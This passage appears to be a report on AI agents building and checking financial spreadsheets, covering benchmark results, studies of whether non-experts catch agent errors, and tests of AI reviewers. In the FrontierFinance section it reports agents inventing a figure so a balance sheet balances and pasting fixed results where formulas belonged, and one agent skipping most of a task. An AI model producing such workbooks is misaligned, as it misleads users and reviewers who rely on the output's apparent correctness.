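Like the public-sector cases, these four can't show how often controls fail, because a firm has nothing to announce when a reviewer catches an error in time. The public learned of these four errors through a bank's report on its own losses, a court motion, a company's notice to investors and an unusually frank study of a fund's culture.

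Errors that make money also attract less attention. Sawt Beirut reports that the Norwegian fund gained from a manual mistake that led it to buy more shares than planned. The fund's deputy head, Trond Grande, said the result could just as well have been a loss, and that such mistakes were "a little more common than you might think". Tangen replied, in effect, that the vast majority of the fund's 36 million transactions in the previous six months had been free of errors. Neither gave an error rate. Because some errors are profitable, a collection of large losses is a poor guide to the average cost of an error.

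### If an agent had built the workbooks

An agent could probably have removed much of the copying and pasting. JPMorgan's reviewers asked for automation, but the CIO did not devote enough technical staff to it. Today the mathematician could ask an agent to link the workbooks or write a program to move the data. For TransAlta, an agent could match prices to contracts by name, so a column shifted by one row would do no harm. But if the agent matched them wrongly, the company might repeat the mistake at every auction until somebody noticed.

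It is less clear whether an agent would have prevented the wrong-month error. An agent that read the instructions itself would probably have used the date they gave, but if Simon had typed 1 December into his request, even a correctly built workbook would have used that date throughout. An agent might be more useful running the year-end comparison every week, since the fund already knew how to find this kind of error and only needed to look sooner.

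An AI agent could easily repeat the Barclays mistake. Agents often read workbooks with code, and pandas, a widely used Python data library, loads hidden rows without marking them as hidden. An agent that converted the list this way would include the same 179 extra contracts. It could also find every hidden row in seconds, but only if someone realised that hidden rows mattered and asked it to look, or if it checked unprompted.

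An agent might well have written JPMorgan's division correctly, since the calculation is standard, but the review would still have been weak. The Model Review Group approved a description of a method, much as people do when they approve an agent's plan in plain words. "Measure the relative change in default rates" could describe either the correct formula or the wrong one. Agents also make it easier to change a model after approval, because one typed request can rewrite formulas across several sheets. An approval would therefore have to apply to a particular version of the file and lapse when somebody edits it.

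An agent would not have protected the reviewers from the traders either. In 2012 the CIO needed a mathematician and months of work to get a model that showed less risk. A trader with an agent could keep asking for new versions until the risk figure fell below the limit. The reviewers would have more models to examine, and might find that nobody in the trading office could explain how they worked.

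## How often agents get spreadsheets wrong, and in what ways

Whether reviewers can keep up with agents depends partly on how many mistakes the agents make. Researchers measure this with *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with known answers or marking rules. Agents now do very well on benchmarks of small edits and much worse on benchmarks that involve building a whole model, so accurate scores can be used to support both favorable and critical views of agents.

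### Small edits and whole models

*SpreadsheetBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues) tests AI systems on 912 questions about real spreadsheets. A typical question comes from an Excel forum user who can't get a lookup formula to match two columns at once. GPT for Work's *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%* reports that the company's Excel agent answered 370 of 400 questions correctly on Verified, a smaller version of the test. Of the other 30 answers, the company considers 19 debatable and only 11 wrong. Scores above 90% were achieved on this smaller version, and the top score on the full set was 70.48%.

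These edits are much smaller than a financial model. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median reference solution uses 10 functions in SpreadsheetBench and 933 in its own finance tasks. Small error rates add up for agents as they do for people. An agent that got each function right 99.9% of the time would get all 10 right 99% of the time, but all 933 only 39% of the time, or somewhat more often if many of them were copies.

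Agents score lower on MBABench as the tasks get harder. The tasks come from modelling competitions and a training course, and an AI grader scores each workbook out of 100 for accuracy, formulas and formatting. The best score was 92.4 on easy tasks, which need no deep knowledge of finance, and 72.6 on medium-hard tasks, which a recent graduate couldn't do without help from an experienced modeller.

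### 101 models built from scratch

Several of the same researchers published a harder benchmark, MBABench-2.0, in October 2026 (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*). Finance experts wrote 101 new tasks for it, so agents are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Each task is a workbook with instructions, assumptions and a list of questions, and the agent has to build the model that answers them. The experts estimated that the longest task would take a modeller with about three years' experience 33 hours.

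The researchers tested 20 agents, made by running eight AI models in products such as Claude for Excel, ChatGPT and Codex. They drew up 129 criteria for a good workbook. One is that every answer is right, and a workbook fails it if any answer is wrong, missing or pasted in. The others describe good practice, such as keeping numbers out of formulas, leaving no rows hidden and making columns wide enough to read.

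To pass, a workbook had to have every answer right and could have at most one violation among the most important of the other criteria, two in the next group, three in the next and two among the least important. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in Codex, passed 16% of the tasks. Many agents with weaker models or products passed none.

Wrong figures explain only part of this. The most accurate agent got every answer right in 59% of tasks rated medium or harder and 45% of hard ones. The top agents solved most easy tasks.

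Even the 59% is a strict measure. A task can have more than a hundred questions, and one mistake anywhere counts as a failure, whether or not it would change a decision. The researchers didn't measure how many errors were material. But the AI grader missed about one violation in nine, so some workbooks that passed probably should have failed.

It is also hard to tell whether 16% is low by human standards, because the researchers did not ask any people to do the tasks. They argue that a human pass rate would depend on who took part, how much time they had and whether anyone reviewed their work. That is true, but it also applies to most comparisons between people and machines. The researchers also did not grade the experts' reference solutions on the other 128 criteria, and admit that these solutions may lack documentation and formatting that the agents had to provide.

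The same workbooks look far better when judged by their average score. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, averaged 90.1 out of 100 for the criteria it met at its highest effort setting. But an agent that returned the original workbook unchanged would score around 50, because many criteria concern layout and formatting. An average score of 90% on financial models therefore doesn't show how many of the models had the right answers.

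OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the research. That makes its unflattering results for their products somewhat more believable.

### Why the answers were wrong

Poeltl and colleagues examined every attempt with a wrong answer and identified five main causes.

| Cause | Share of failed attempts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the instructions | 44% | The agent paid staff a full month's salary twice a month |
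| Poor professional judgement | 28% | It compared a profit that included other income with a budget figure that left it out |
| Delivery failure | 15% | It left every answer cell blank, or its formulas showed `#NAME?` after recalculation |
| Faulty implementation | 11% | It modelled 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
| Missing sense check | 2% | It let the share of customers using a product grow past 100%, which made the market about 50 times too large |

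Delivery failures are the least dangerous, since anyone can see a blank cell or an error message. They can happen because agents often write workbooks with openpyxl, a Python library. GRID's *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without* explains that openpyxl can read and write spreadsheet files but can't calculate formulas. An agent that uses it alone may not discover that a formula is broken. GRID sells a calculation engine, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but Poeltl and colleagues also had to add a separate program to recalculate workbooks in the agent system they built.

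Misread instructions are much harder to spot. If an agent budgets an employee's full $5,000 monthly salary twice a month, the yearly cost comes to $120,000 instead of $60,000. The formula is valid and does what the agent intended, so a reviewer would need to compare it with the payroll instructions to find the mistake.

Recognising errors of judgement requires more knowledge, because the instructions may not mention the point. In one task, the agent repaid debt only from cash and left the company's available bank credit line unused. The researchers counted this as an error because an expert would have used the credit line without being told to.

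The researchers conclude that stronger agents make far fewer errors in building and delivering financial models, but no fewer misreadings or errors of judgement. Among the 12 agents that ran on Claude or GPT models, misreading and poor judgement caused 85% of the failures, and building or delivery errors caused 13%. For the eight agents that ran on other AI models, the shares were 52% and 47%.

Suppose a weaker agent fails 100 tasks, 52 of them through misreading or poor judgement. If a stronger agent fails the same 52 and they make up 85% of its failures, it fails about 61 tasks in total, and only about nine of those failures come from building or delivery faults.

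One likely reason is that faults in building a workbook often produce visible signs, such as an error message or a balance sheet that doesn't balance, which an agent can notice and fix. When the agent misreads an instruction, the workbook still runs without errors, and any test the agent writes will probably be based on the same misreading.

Agents did best when a task followed a well-known method. Most were nearly perfect at pricing bonds, comparing companies and calculating financial ratios, even on tasks rated hard. They may therefore be more reliable for a standard loan table than for a short calculation with an unusual condition.

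The experts had also repeatedly revised the instructions to remove ambiguities. A non-expert who types two sentences into a side panel leaves much more open to interpretation and may not know which conventions to mention. The benchmark probably understates how often agents misunderstand such users, although those users will also tend to ask for simpler models.

### A company forecast day by day

One medium-hard task shows how many small details a large model has to get right. The agent must forecast a company's three financial statements for every day of ten years, 3,653 days in all. It then has to value the company and answer 130 questions. Poeltl and colleagues estimate that a person would need about nine hours. They give examples of what can go wrong:

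- If the agent leaves a $100 expense out of the cash flow on one day, the cash balance is wrong on every day after it.
- A cost of $100 a day comes to $3,100 in January and $2,800 in February. An agent that takes a shortcut and divides the yearly $36,500 by 12 gets $3,041.67 for both.
- Some costs average $100 a day but arise only on weekdays. Each weekday must then carry $140, or the weekly total is $500 instead of $700.
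- The task asks for the company's value on 20 July 2027, but Excel's NPV function gives the value at the end of 2026, which is 201 days earlier. At a discount rate of 10%, that would make the company look about 5% too cheap.
- The discount rate depends on the value of the company's shares, which depends on the discount rate. An agent that assumes a value of $60 million and calculates $80 million has to feed the new value back in and repeat until the two agree.

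None of these steps is difficult, and skipping a valuation step still gives a reasonable-looking value. The timing mistake closely resembles the faulty exponent in the five-payment example.

Seven agents wrongly answered a question about share capital, the money shareholders have paid into the company. The correct answer was the amount of cash that had moved, 26.4 million, but they gave the balance, 933.6 million. GPT-5.6 Sol, in ChatGPT for Excel, built the daily balance sheet incorrectly and got the cash wrong by about 47 million. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, skipped most of the work by forecasting 120 months instead of 3,653 days.

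Only Claude Fable 5.1, running in Anthropic's Claude Cowork, answered all 130 questions correctly, but its workbook still failed. The dates and the ten-year period were hard-coded, so nobody could extend or shift the forecast without rebuilding parts of it. The workbook also broke when key inputs changed substantially. These were two violations in the most important group of criteria, and a workbook can have only one and still pass.

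That verdict is too harsh for someone who needs a single valuation on a single date, because the figure was right. But people usually keep working with a valuation. If the deal slips by three months, or the buyer wants to know what happens if revenue halves, this workbook could give wrong figures or stop working. Of the 14 agents that did not run in the researchers' own system, 11 built workbooks with a similarly fixed time period.

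### Correct figures in a workbook that is hard to use

Hardcoded values were a bigger problem in the first MBABench. Finance experts who inspected the workbooks noticed that Claude for Excel, ChatGPT for Excel and ChatGPT Pro tended to put plain numbers where formulas belonged. The numbers were usually correct, so the agents had evidently calculated them somewhere else. In one task, the web version of Claude filled the output columns of a trading simulation with more than 1,000 rows of pasted results. Someone checking those results would have found no errors, but couldn't have traced how they were calculated.

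Yen and colleagues also describe an error that checking the answer would have missed. The web version of Claude had to add up four quarters of results and picked the wrong four, but the quarters were so similar that the answer was still right. The Dartmouth auditors found many errors of this kind in workbooks built by people, and such errors are harmless only until the inputs change.

Agents seem to have improved since. Although MBABench-2.0 counts pasted answers as wrong, pasting is not among the five main causes of failure. But Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash still often typed the main results as fixed numbers into the summary page, a part that matters to non-experts. Those numbers don't update when an input changes.

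The product a model runs in also affects the workbook it produces. In the first MBABench, the same model did much better in its developer's own web and coding products than in a system the researchers built. In later results that separate accuracy from quality, Poeltl and colleagues found that switching commercial products had little effect on whether a model's figures were right, but a large effect on how often its workbooks passed.

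The Excel add-ins did worse here than the same models in the companies' web products. Their workbooks often lacked sources for the assumptions, names for the key inputs and notes on the formulas. People who work in Excel will naturally choose the add-in, which produces figures about as accurate as the web product's but in a workbook that is harder to audit.

Some of the weaknesses make later mistakes more likely. The agents in the Excel add-ins tended to put a total directly below the last item in a list, with a fixed range. If a user inserts another item above the total, the sum can omit it, which is a range error much like Reinhart and Rogoff's. Many other agents set limits on what a user could type into an input cell but switched off the warning, so someone who entered 10 instead of 10% would get no message.

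Schnoor's list of bad habits included inflexible and overbuilt formulas, and the benchmark results support him on both. In one hard task, Claude Fable 5.1 got every answer right but used deeply nested formulas spread over roughly 150,000 cells. A reviewer checking 100 formulas an hour, the rate software teams use for reading code, would need weeks to get through even a small fraction of them, unless most were copies.

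### Leases missing from a correct-looking answer

Many spreadsheet models start from a workbook that somebody else made, and an agent that overlooks part of it will build on incomplete figures. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tests how well agents read such files. The benchmark has 70 questions in 13 fields, from construction to healthcare, each about one workbook or data file. The agent answers in words and does not have to build anything.

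Of the 20 systems, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, getting everything right in 38.3% of its attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 followed with 30.3%, and the median was 19.3%.

In one question, a property professional asked for a table of the leases on which the rent discount would end or the tenant could leave early. Nine leases met one of these conditions. The AI model Muse Spark 1.3 correctly listed six of them, with the right rental values in dollars. It left out the three that qualified only because the tenant could leave early. Those three were on a separate sheet called BreakClauses, and a filter hid one of them.

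Someone who checked each line of that table against the workbook would find no mistakes. To notice the missing leases, they would have to redo the question from the start or already know about the other sheet. A landlord who used the table to forecast rent would overlook three tenants who might leave.

GPT-6 Astra made a worse mistake with a workbook that tracked product certifications. It recommended two products that looked equally ready on the main sheet, although only one had clearance. It also reported that the workbook did not identify who was handling a pending certification, but another sheet did. A user is likely to believe such a statement because checking it means searching the whole file.

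Agents can miss evidence because of the way they load a workbook. Garre and colleagues point out that reading it into a data table in Python keeps the values but drops the comments, colours and drawings. In one of their files, the only label for an electrical cabinet was in a picture pasted onto a sheet. Gemini 3.8 Flash named a different cabinet, which it had taken from a list.

The 38.3% success rate comes from tasks that are harder for AI than a random sample would be, so it should not be read as typical. Professionals wrote each task around a kind of work in which AI models had already failed them. To pass, an answer also has to meet every criterion for its task, and there are about 11 on average. An agent that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about 39% of the tasks. Surge AI, where the three researchers work, sells training data to AI developers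 and benefits if models appear to have a lot left to learn.

For a list of leases, though, strict marking makes sense, because a forecast that covers two-thirds of them is wrong.

These results also go out of date quickly. Gemini 4 Argon scored 28 percentage points higher than its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose score would have been about 10%. MBABench-2.0 tested neither Gemini 4 Argon nor Claude Opus 5.5, and developers have released newer models since, so its top score of 16% may already be too low for current models.

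### Agents and human experts on the same tasks

*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with people, which MBABench-2.0 does not. Finance professionals with two to five years' experience received the same instructions and marking rules as the agents. Between them they built ten models, including a buyout of the games company Electronic Arts and a forecast for the drug company Merck. Graders scored the workbooks and judged whether each was worth repairing.

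| | Average score | Quicker to rebuild than repair | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 77.2% | 1 of 10 | 18.3 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.9% | 2 of 10 | 58 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.8% | 6 of 10 | 43 minutes |

The gap between the people and GPT-5.4 is less certain than it looks. GPT-5.4 scored higher on three of the ten tasks, and one forecast, for the technology company Rackspace, accounts for nearly half of the total difference. The grading also wasn't blind. A finance expert graded the human workbooks, while data annotators graded the agents' workbooks and a finance analyst checked the annotators' scores. By contrast, the expert graders for GDPval, a benchmark that covers 44 occupations, aren't told which work is human, according to Epoch AI.

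The result for Claude Opus 4.6 is clearer. Six out of ten of its workbooks weren't worth repairing, which fits Feldman's low opinion of the model better than Schnoor's higher one.

Both agents were good at finding information in company reports but often put fixed numbers where the model needed formulas. One agent built about 88 hidden rows with white text to imitate a feature that Excel already has. Several balance sheets balanced only because an agent had made up a figure to close the gap. Such a balance sheet is more dangerous than one that doesn't balance, because reviewers use the balance as a quick test of the whole model.

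The human experts' models had sound formulas and a clear structure, but their forecasts were sometimes simplistic. Some experts assumed a cost would stay at a fixed percentage of sales, or used a short historical average despite an obvious trend. Judgement was therefore a weak point for people too, and a reviewer would have to question the assumptions whether a person or an agent built the model.

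Both AI models date from early 2026. By autumn, the agents in MBABench-2.0 usually wrote working formulas with correct references, so the faults in construction have probably become rarer. The professionals also worked without the plug-ins they normally use, which may have slowed them down.

The Dartmouth audit gives a rough comparison with ordinary workplace spreadsheets. Of its 25 workbooks, 11 (44%) had an error that changed a figure. In MBABench-2.0, the most accurate agent got at least one answer wrong in 41% of the tasks rated medium or harder. The two rates are close mostly by chance. The agents submitted first versions, while companies were already using the Dartmouth workbooks and had had time to correct them. On the other hand, the auditors examined whole workbooks, and the benchmark checked only a sample of the results in each financial model.

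Agents compare better with people on small problems. About half of the small spreadsheets people built in Panko's collection of experiments contained an error. The top agents now solve most of the easy tasks in MBABench-2.0, which are harder than the two-wall problem. For a calculation the size of the two-wall problem, an agent working alone probably makes fewer mistakes than the person who asked for it would.

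## Whether non-experts can spot an agent's mistakes

The person who asks an agent for a workbook is usually the first to look at it and may be the only one who does. Many of the mistakes in large agent-built models come from misread instructions and poor judgement, which produce no error message, so a person has to notice them. Nobody seems to have measured directly how often people who can't read formulas notice these mistakes. The recent experiments with spreadsheet agents recruited people with spreadsheet experience, and the closest evidence about non-experts comes from data analysis.

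### When people know there are mistakes to find

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, recruited ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional experience in programming or data science. Each judged eight AI-generated analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from a fictional television company. They saw a plain-English account of what the code did and found, but not the code itself.

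The study encouraged participants to be careful. Each task carried a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and participants had to restate the method in their own words before judging it. The three best participants earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 fee.

Every analysis had at least one flaw. Participants didn't find any of the flaws consistently, and all of them missed some that could have led to a bad decision. In one task, the AI had to estimate how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200. It tried only $1,000, and half of the participants noticed. In another, it looked for the best level of factors such as advertising spending but never tried going above past levels. No participant objected, although a marketer shouldn't need statistics to consider spending more than before.

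Some of the objections were wrong. One participant wanted the AI to use more of the data for testing its forecast than for building it, which would probably have made the forecast worse. If a non-expert gives an agent feedback like that, the agent may spoil a correct model.

Virk and Liu then showed 18 other people analyses set out in separate steps. Eight of the nine who saw only the steps noticed the pricing mistake. Only four of the nine who also saw two alternative methods for each step noticed it, although the alternatives seemed to help on half the tasks. With groups this small, the results show little more than that clear steps make a simple mistake easier to see.

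The AI model in this study is well out of date, but the study tested people, who have changed less than AI models have. Participants had no workbook to experiment with, which made their task harder than a spreadsheet user's. But the researchers had corrected the AI's explanations by hand to match the code, which is help a real user doesn't get.

People who can write formulas also struggle to spot mistakes. In the *ColDeco* study, 24 spreadsheet users, 18 of them at least moderately experienced programmers, checked four columns that an AI model had calculated. They had up to seven minutes to decide whether each was right. Two of the columns were correct, and participants said so in 43 of 48 attempts. The other two columns had errors in a small number of rows. Participants judged these columns correctly in 20 of 48 attempts, judged them wrongly in 12, and ran out of time in 16.

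The researchers blame the time limit and think people would succeed without it. The time limit explains the 16 unfinished attempts better than the 12 wrong answers. Among those who finished, 63% were right, close to the share of planted errors that reviewers find in ordinary spreadsheets. An agent's workbook may contain dozens of such columns.

How people check an analysis also affects which mistakes they can find. For *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023), Ken Gu and colleagues watched 22 employees of a software company check analyses made by an AI. Half of them did most of their own analysis in spreadsheets. Participants often focused on the AI's procedure and used the data only as support. Reading the procedure can reveal that a percentage was calculated from the wrong total, which was one of the errors in the study. It helps less when the steps sound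 right. In another analysis, the AI listed the top-rated Nivea products but left out everything under the name "Nivea Men", and people had to look through the brands in the data to notice.

### When people are just trying to finish

In those three studies, checking was the whole task. At work it competes with everything else, and people seem to do little of it.

In *TableTalk*, Liang, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had 20 spreadsheet users build workbooks with two agents. One task was to calculate students' overall grades from weighted marks for homework, participation and exams. Participants did very little testing with either agent. Six other spreadsheet users later examined the workbooks and found formula errors in both agents' output. The tasks were too long for the 15 minutes allowed, which gave participants a good reason to skip testing, although people at work also face deadlines.

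One participant wanted the sheet to show "Excellent" for a grade of 100%. When the result looked wrong, the participant described the rule again instead of opening the formula. The agent rewrote the formula, but the values on the screen stayed the same, so the participant didn't realise it had changed.

Scientists who use AI to write code also describe fairly light checks. In the survey reported in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 53% said they ran the code to see whether it worked, 19% said they read it, and 7.5% said they compared the output with a known result. They described their checks in their own words and may have left some out. Excel runs every formula automatically, so for a spreadsheet user the most common check amounts to seeing no error message.

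Confidence may explain some of this. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who use AI at work and collected 936 examples of how they use it. Campus Technology reported in *Study: Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025) that people with more confidence in the AI tended to think less critically about its output, while those with more confidence in their own skills tended to think more critically. These are self-reports, and they can't show cause and effect. If the same is true of spreadsheets, non-experts would probably examine an agent's work less critically, because they have little reason to trust their own skills over the agent's.

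### Why a wrong workbook looks right

A workbook's polish is a poor guide to its accuracy. In the *TableTalk* study, six evaluators commented on workbooks made by the researchers' own agent. Of their remarks about polish and completeness, 86% were favourable, compared with only half of their remarks about correctness.

The agent's explanation may not help either, because an agent that has misread a contract will base its explanation on the same misreading. Its summary, like the plan it shows beforehand, may fit the correct discounting model and the faulty one equally well.

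*Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023) describes a better kind of explanation. The title is the paper's term for using software to help a person check an AI system's output. One of the paper's prototypes translates the generated code back into plain steps, such as "Column sales divided by 12". A description drawn from the faulty model's own formula would have to state how many years each payment is discounted, but the reader would still have to recognise that the number is one too low.

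They also argue that experience reviewing other people's work helps less when checking AI output. A manager who reviews a colleague's budget has some idea of what the colleague meant to do and where people usually make mistakes, but AI systems make different ones.

The number of cells can also make mistakes hard to spot. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, first tried highlighting every cell their agent changed. Four of the eight people who tested this complained that they could see the new values but not the logic behind them, and clicking through a large range was impractical. The researchers decided that if one formula fills 500 cells, the software should show that formula once. This works well if the cells do share a formula, but it would be much less useful with the agent that wrote Schnoor 1,000 different formulas for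 1,000 rows.

An omission, such as the three missing leases, leaves nothing to highlight. Virk and Liu's participants noticed faulty steps more often than missing ones, and none of the first ten named a factor that the AI should have added to its sales forecast.

### Checks that do not require reading formulas

A non-expert can still test how the numbers behave and compare them with documents. The table applies six checks to the five payments of 100, which are worth 379.08 at a rate of 10%. It leaves out the wrong-unit error because the resulting total of 10.00 already looks wrong.

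| Check | On the five payments | Errors it reveals | Errors that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change an input | Raise the rate to 12%; the total should fall | Pasted total | Faulty exponent, short range, wrong sign, omission, wrong assumption |
| Try an extreme value | Set the rate to 0%; the total should be 500 | Short range (400), wrong sign (300), pasted total (379.08) | Faulty exponent, omission, wrong assumption |
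| Reconcile the total | Add up the five discounted payments with a calculator | Short range; pasted total, once the rate has changed | Faulty exponent, wrong sign, omission, wrong assumption |
| Recalculate one case by hand | Work out the first payment, which should be 90.91 | Faulty exponent (100.00) | Short range, pasted total, wrong sign in year three, omission, wrong assumption |
| Trace figures to their source | Compare the workbook with the contract and the payer's accounts | Wrong sign, omission, wrong assumption | Faulty exponent, short range, pasted total |
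| Ask for a list of changes | Ask the agent which cells it changed and how | Pasted total, if the agent mentions it | Probably all the others |

Almost every check misses the faulty exponent. Even a rate of 0% doesn't reveal it, because dividing by one changes nothing and both models give 500. A very high rate works better. At a million percent, money due in a year should be worth almost nothing today, but the faulty model still shows about 100 because it doesn't discount the first payment.

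The first payment alone is simpler to check. Anyone who accepts that 100 next year is worth less than 100 today can see that a present value of 100.00 is wrong, even without knowing that the correct figure is 90.91.

Tracing has to start from the documents to catch omissions. If the workbook leaves out the 50 that the buyer owes in year five, every figure in it can still match the contract. A checker who goes through the contract and looks for each term in the workbook will find the missing cost.

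An agent's list of changes has the same weakness as its explanation, since both rely on the agent's own account. The list is more useful if it gives the old and new formula for each changed cell, and better still if ordinary software produces it by comparing two saved copies of the file.

Three of the checks together catch all six errors: setting the rate to 0%, recalculating the first payment, and comparing the contract with the workbook. This is only partly reassuring, because it's easy to pick the right checks when you already know the errors.

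To check a result, a person needs to know what answer to expect. Most people know that five payments of 100 add up to 500, but few know how a company's valuation should change when its customers start paying a month later. In a big model, checking one case may also miss errors in others. For example, if some costs arise only on weekdays, a forecast can be right for a Tuesday and wrong for a Sunday.

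People who change inputs may not notice the errors that show up in the results, and few of Teo and Tan's participants corrected any errors this way. Checking can also damage the spreadsheet, because typing a zero into a payment cell that contains a formula replaces the formula with a hardcoded value. It is safer to experiment on a copy.

Non-experts are more likely to spot mistakes about things they know well. If an agent's spreadsheet counted a full month's salary twice a month, an owner who knew nothing about Excel could look up one employee's yearly pay and see at once that it had doubled.

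### Whether product features help

Software companies and researchers have built many features to make checking easier. Users tend to like these features, but there is little evidence so far that the features help them find more errors.

Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, tested a Plan Mode in which an Excel agent asks questions and writes a plan before it changes the workbook. Twenty-four people each did two similar tasks, such as making a personal budget or choosing a film, one with Plan Mode and one without. The finished workbooks were much alike with and without it. Fourteen people praised being able to edit the plan, but only ten changed the first plan at all, and only two edited it directly.

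The researchers limited the plans to seven sentences without technical details, so the plans could hardly have exposed a wrong formula. Microsoft has since added Plan Mode to Copilot in Excel.

The questions look more promising than the plans. Participants answered 88 of the 99 questions the agent asked. Anyone with the contract can say whether payments arrive at the start or the end of each year, and their answer settles in advance the point that is hardest to spot afterwards. However, the agent has to detect that something is uncertain before it can ask, and it probably won't if it has misread an instruction. The study also couldn't test whether questions prevent errors, because there is no correct choice of film.

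Sabouri and colleagues tested a tool called PISTA, which stops after each important step, shows what the agent did and why, and lets the user correct that step before the agent continues. Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, used both PISTA and a plain version of the same agent. On average they met 53% of a task's requirements with PISTA and 50% without it. The number of problems found per session was 2.12 with PISTA and 1.75 without it, but that includes problems the software pointed out, and the researchers don't report the difference as statistically significant.

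PISTA improved people's understanding. Users explained more fully what the agent had done and needed shorter requests to correct it. The researchers conclude that users should take part in each decision instead of reviewing a finished workbook. They may be right, but the evidence that this catches more errors comes mainly from participants' own reports.

Only six of the 16 participants used the feature that displays the formula. One participant trusted PISTA more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". That trust didn't justify less checking, because PISTA made the agent easier to follow without making it more accurate.

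The *ColDeco* study also found that users can like a feature without benefiting from it. The tool's helper columns split a calculation into visible steps, and users rated them 4.5 out of 5 on average for showing the values at each step. But on a task about television shows, two of the 12 people with helper columns reached the right verdict, compared with seven of the 12 without them. The difference could be due to chance, and the calculation had so many steps that the extra columns may have overwhelmed people. Microsoft researchers worked on all three tools, so the company had no obvious reason to want such lukewarm results.

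In June, Microsoft added features for tracing Copilot's work in Excel (Priyadarshini, *Microsoft Copilot can now handle more of your finance work in Excel*, 2026), but nobody seems to have measured whether change logs or cell citations help people find errors. A cell citation links a statement to the cells it is based on, which makes a wrong figure quicker to trace. Citations help much less with omissions. In the table of leases, all six would have led to correct rows, and none would have pointed to the missing tenants.

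Undo is useful because people experiment more freely when they can go back. Five of the eight people who tried an early version of Sabouri's tool were reluctant to make changes whose effects they couldn't predict. When a correction affected later steps, the finished tool kept the version from before the correction, and 15 of the 16 participants used this feature.

When Pearl tried Claude's Excel add-in, she found no undo button, and she lost some of her data when she asked the agent to reverse its changes. She also had no easy way to follow an edit that affected other parts of the model, and checking the agent's work took her longer than checking her own. Saving a copy before each request would have protected her data and given a reviewer two files to compare.

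## Whether a second AI system can do the checking

Since non-experts miss many of an agent's mistakes, Boucher and others suggest having a second AI system check the workbook. Current systems find most errors that researchers plant in a workbook. They do worst when a valid formula returns a believable but wrong number, as often happens when an agent misreads its instructions.

### Planted errors in small sheets

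In *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, Thorne (2025) tested 20 AI models on finding 12 errors planted in a simple profit-and-loss sheet for a computer chip factory. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12, and the weakest model, ChatGPT-4o mini, found two. The median was nine, or 75%. Human reviewers find about 60% of errors on average in such experiments, though those experiments used other spreadsheets.

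The models tended to miss different errors than people do. The more advanced ones usually noticed formulas that pointed to the wrong cells, but many models overlooked a unit price of 50 that should have been 500, or a month spelled "Decemeber". People catch nearly all simple typing mistakes but do much worse with faulty logic. A person and an AI system may therefore make a better pair of reviewers than two people or two AI systems. Neither people nor AI systems reliably catch omissions, and several of Thorne's models failed to notice that profit formulas left out fixed costs.

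In a harder test, the models had to correct four faulty formulas about the sides of a triangle. Finding each error earned one point and fixing it earned another, and the best score was three out of eight. No model noticed that the formula for the shortest side returned the wrong side. ChatGPT-4.5, which had found 11 of the 12 errors in the factory sheet, scored zero. All these models are now obsolete, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

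### Seventy-two errors in a real model

A much more realistic test used a real model of a cancer treatment's costs and benefits, with 24 sheets and about 91,000 formula cells. Ribes, Szende and colleagues presented the results in *Can a Large Language Model Quality Control a Health-Economic Model?* at a health economics conference in November 2026. They planted 72 errors, each in its own copy of the workbook, and put all 72 together in one more copy. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed every copy three times, with plain prompts and no special tools.

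When each workbook contained one error, Claude found between 56 and 60 of the 72 errors in each round, or about 80%. It caught nearly all the faults in calculation logic, hardcoded values and broken formulas. It was weakest at finding wrong units and incorrectly copied figures.

The researchers counted an error as detected if at least two of the three rounds found it. By that measure, 58 of the 72 errors, or 81%, were detected. The other 14 were valid formulas that returned believable numbers. Some of the values could be checked only against a source document. Other formulas were in isolated cells with no similar formulas nearby for comparison, or pointed to a wrong cell that held a plausible figure.

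Such a review would probably catch fewer than 81% of an agent's own mistakes. In MBABench-2.0, misread instructions and poor judgement caused most of the wrong answers, and a reviewer who sees only the workbook can't tell that its builder misread the instructions. Ribes and colleagues also don't list omissions as a separate type of error.

In the copy with all 72 errors, Claude found only 33 (46%) in at least two rounds and 51 (71%) in at least one, and raised seven false alarms. Real workbooks often have several errors, but ordinarily fewer than 72. The second Dartmouth audit found an average of about five per workbook.

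Claude flagged a median of eight cells per review. Since most of the workbooks had only one planted error, the other flagged cells may have been false alarms, weaknesses in the original model or cells that the error affected. Eight cells out of 91,000 is a very short list for an expert to check, but a non-expert would have to decide which of them mattered without being able to read their formulas.

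Ribes and colleagues conclude that human quality control remains essential. They work for a consultancy, which may have an interest in that conclusion, but they also expect source documents or a more advanced setup would narrow the gap.

### Finding and repairing unknown faults

In the debugging tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2*, an agent must repair errors as well as find them. Financial experts planted errors of ten types in 100 workbooks, which average 21 sheets each. The agent isn't told what kind of errors to look for or where they are. A typical task requires changes to hundreds of cells, because one faulty formula affects every cell that depends on it.

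Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the eight models tested, corrected 50% of these cells on average but completely repaired only 12 of the 100 workbooks. In a complete repair, every cell matches the reference solution, including those that were already correct. The other 88 workbooks therefore had about 44% of the necessary corrections on average, so most of Claude's failures were partial repairs.

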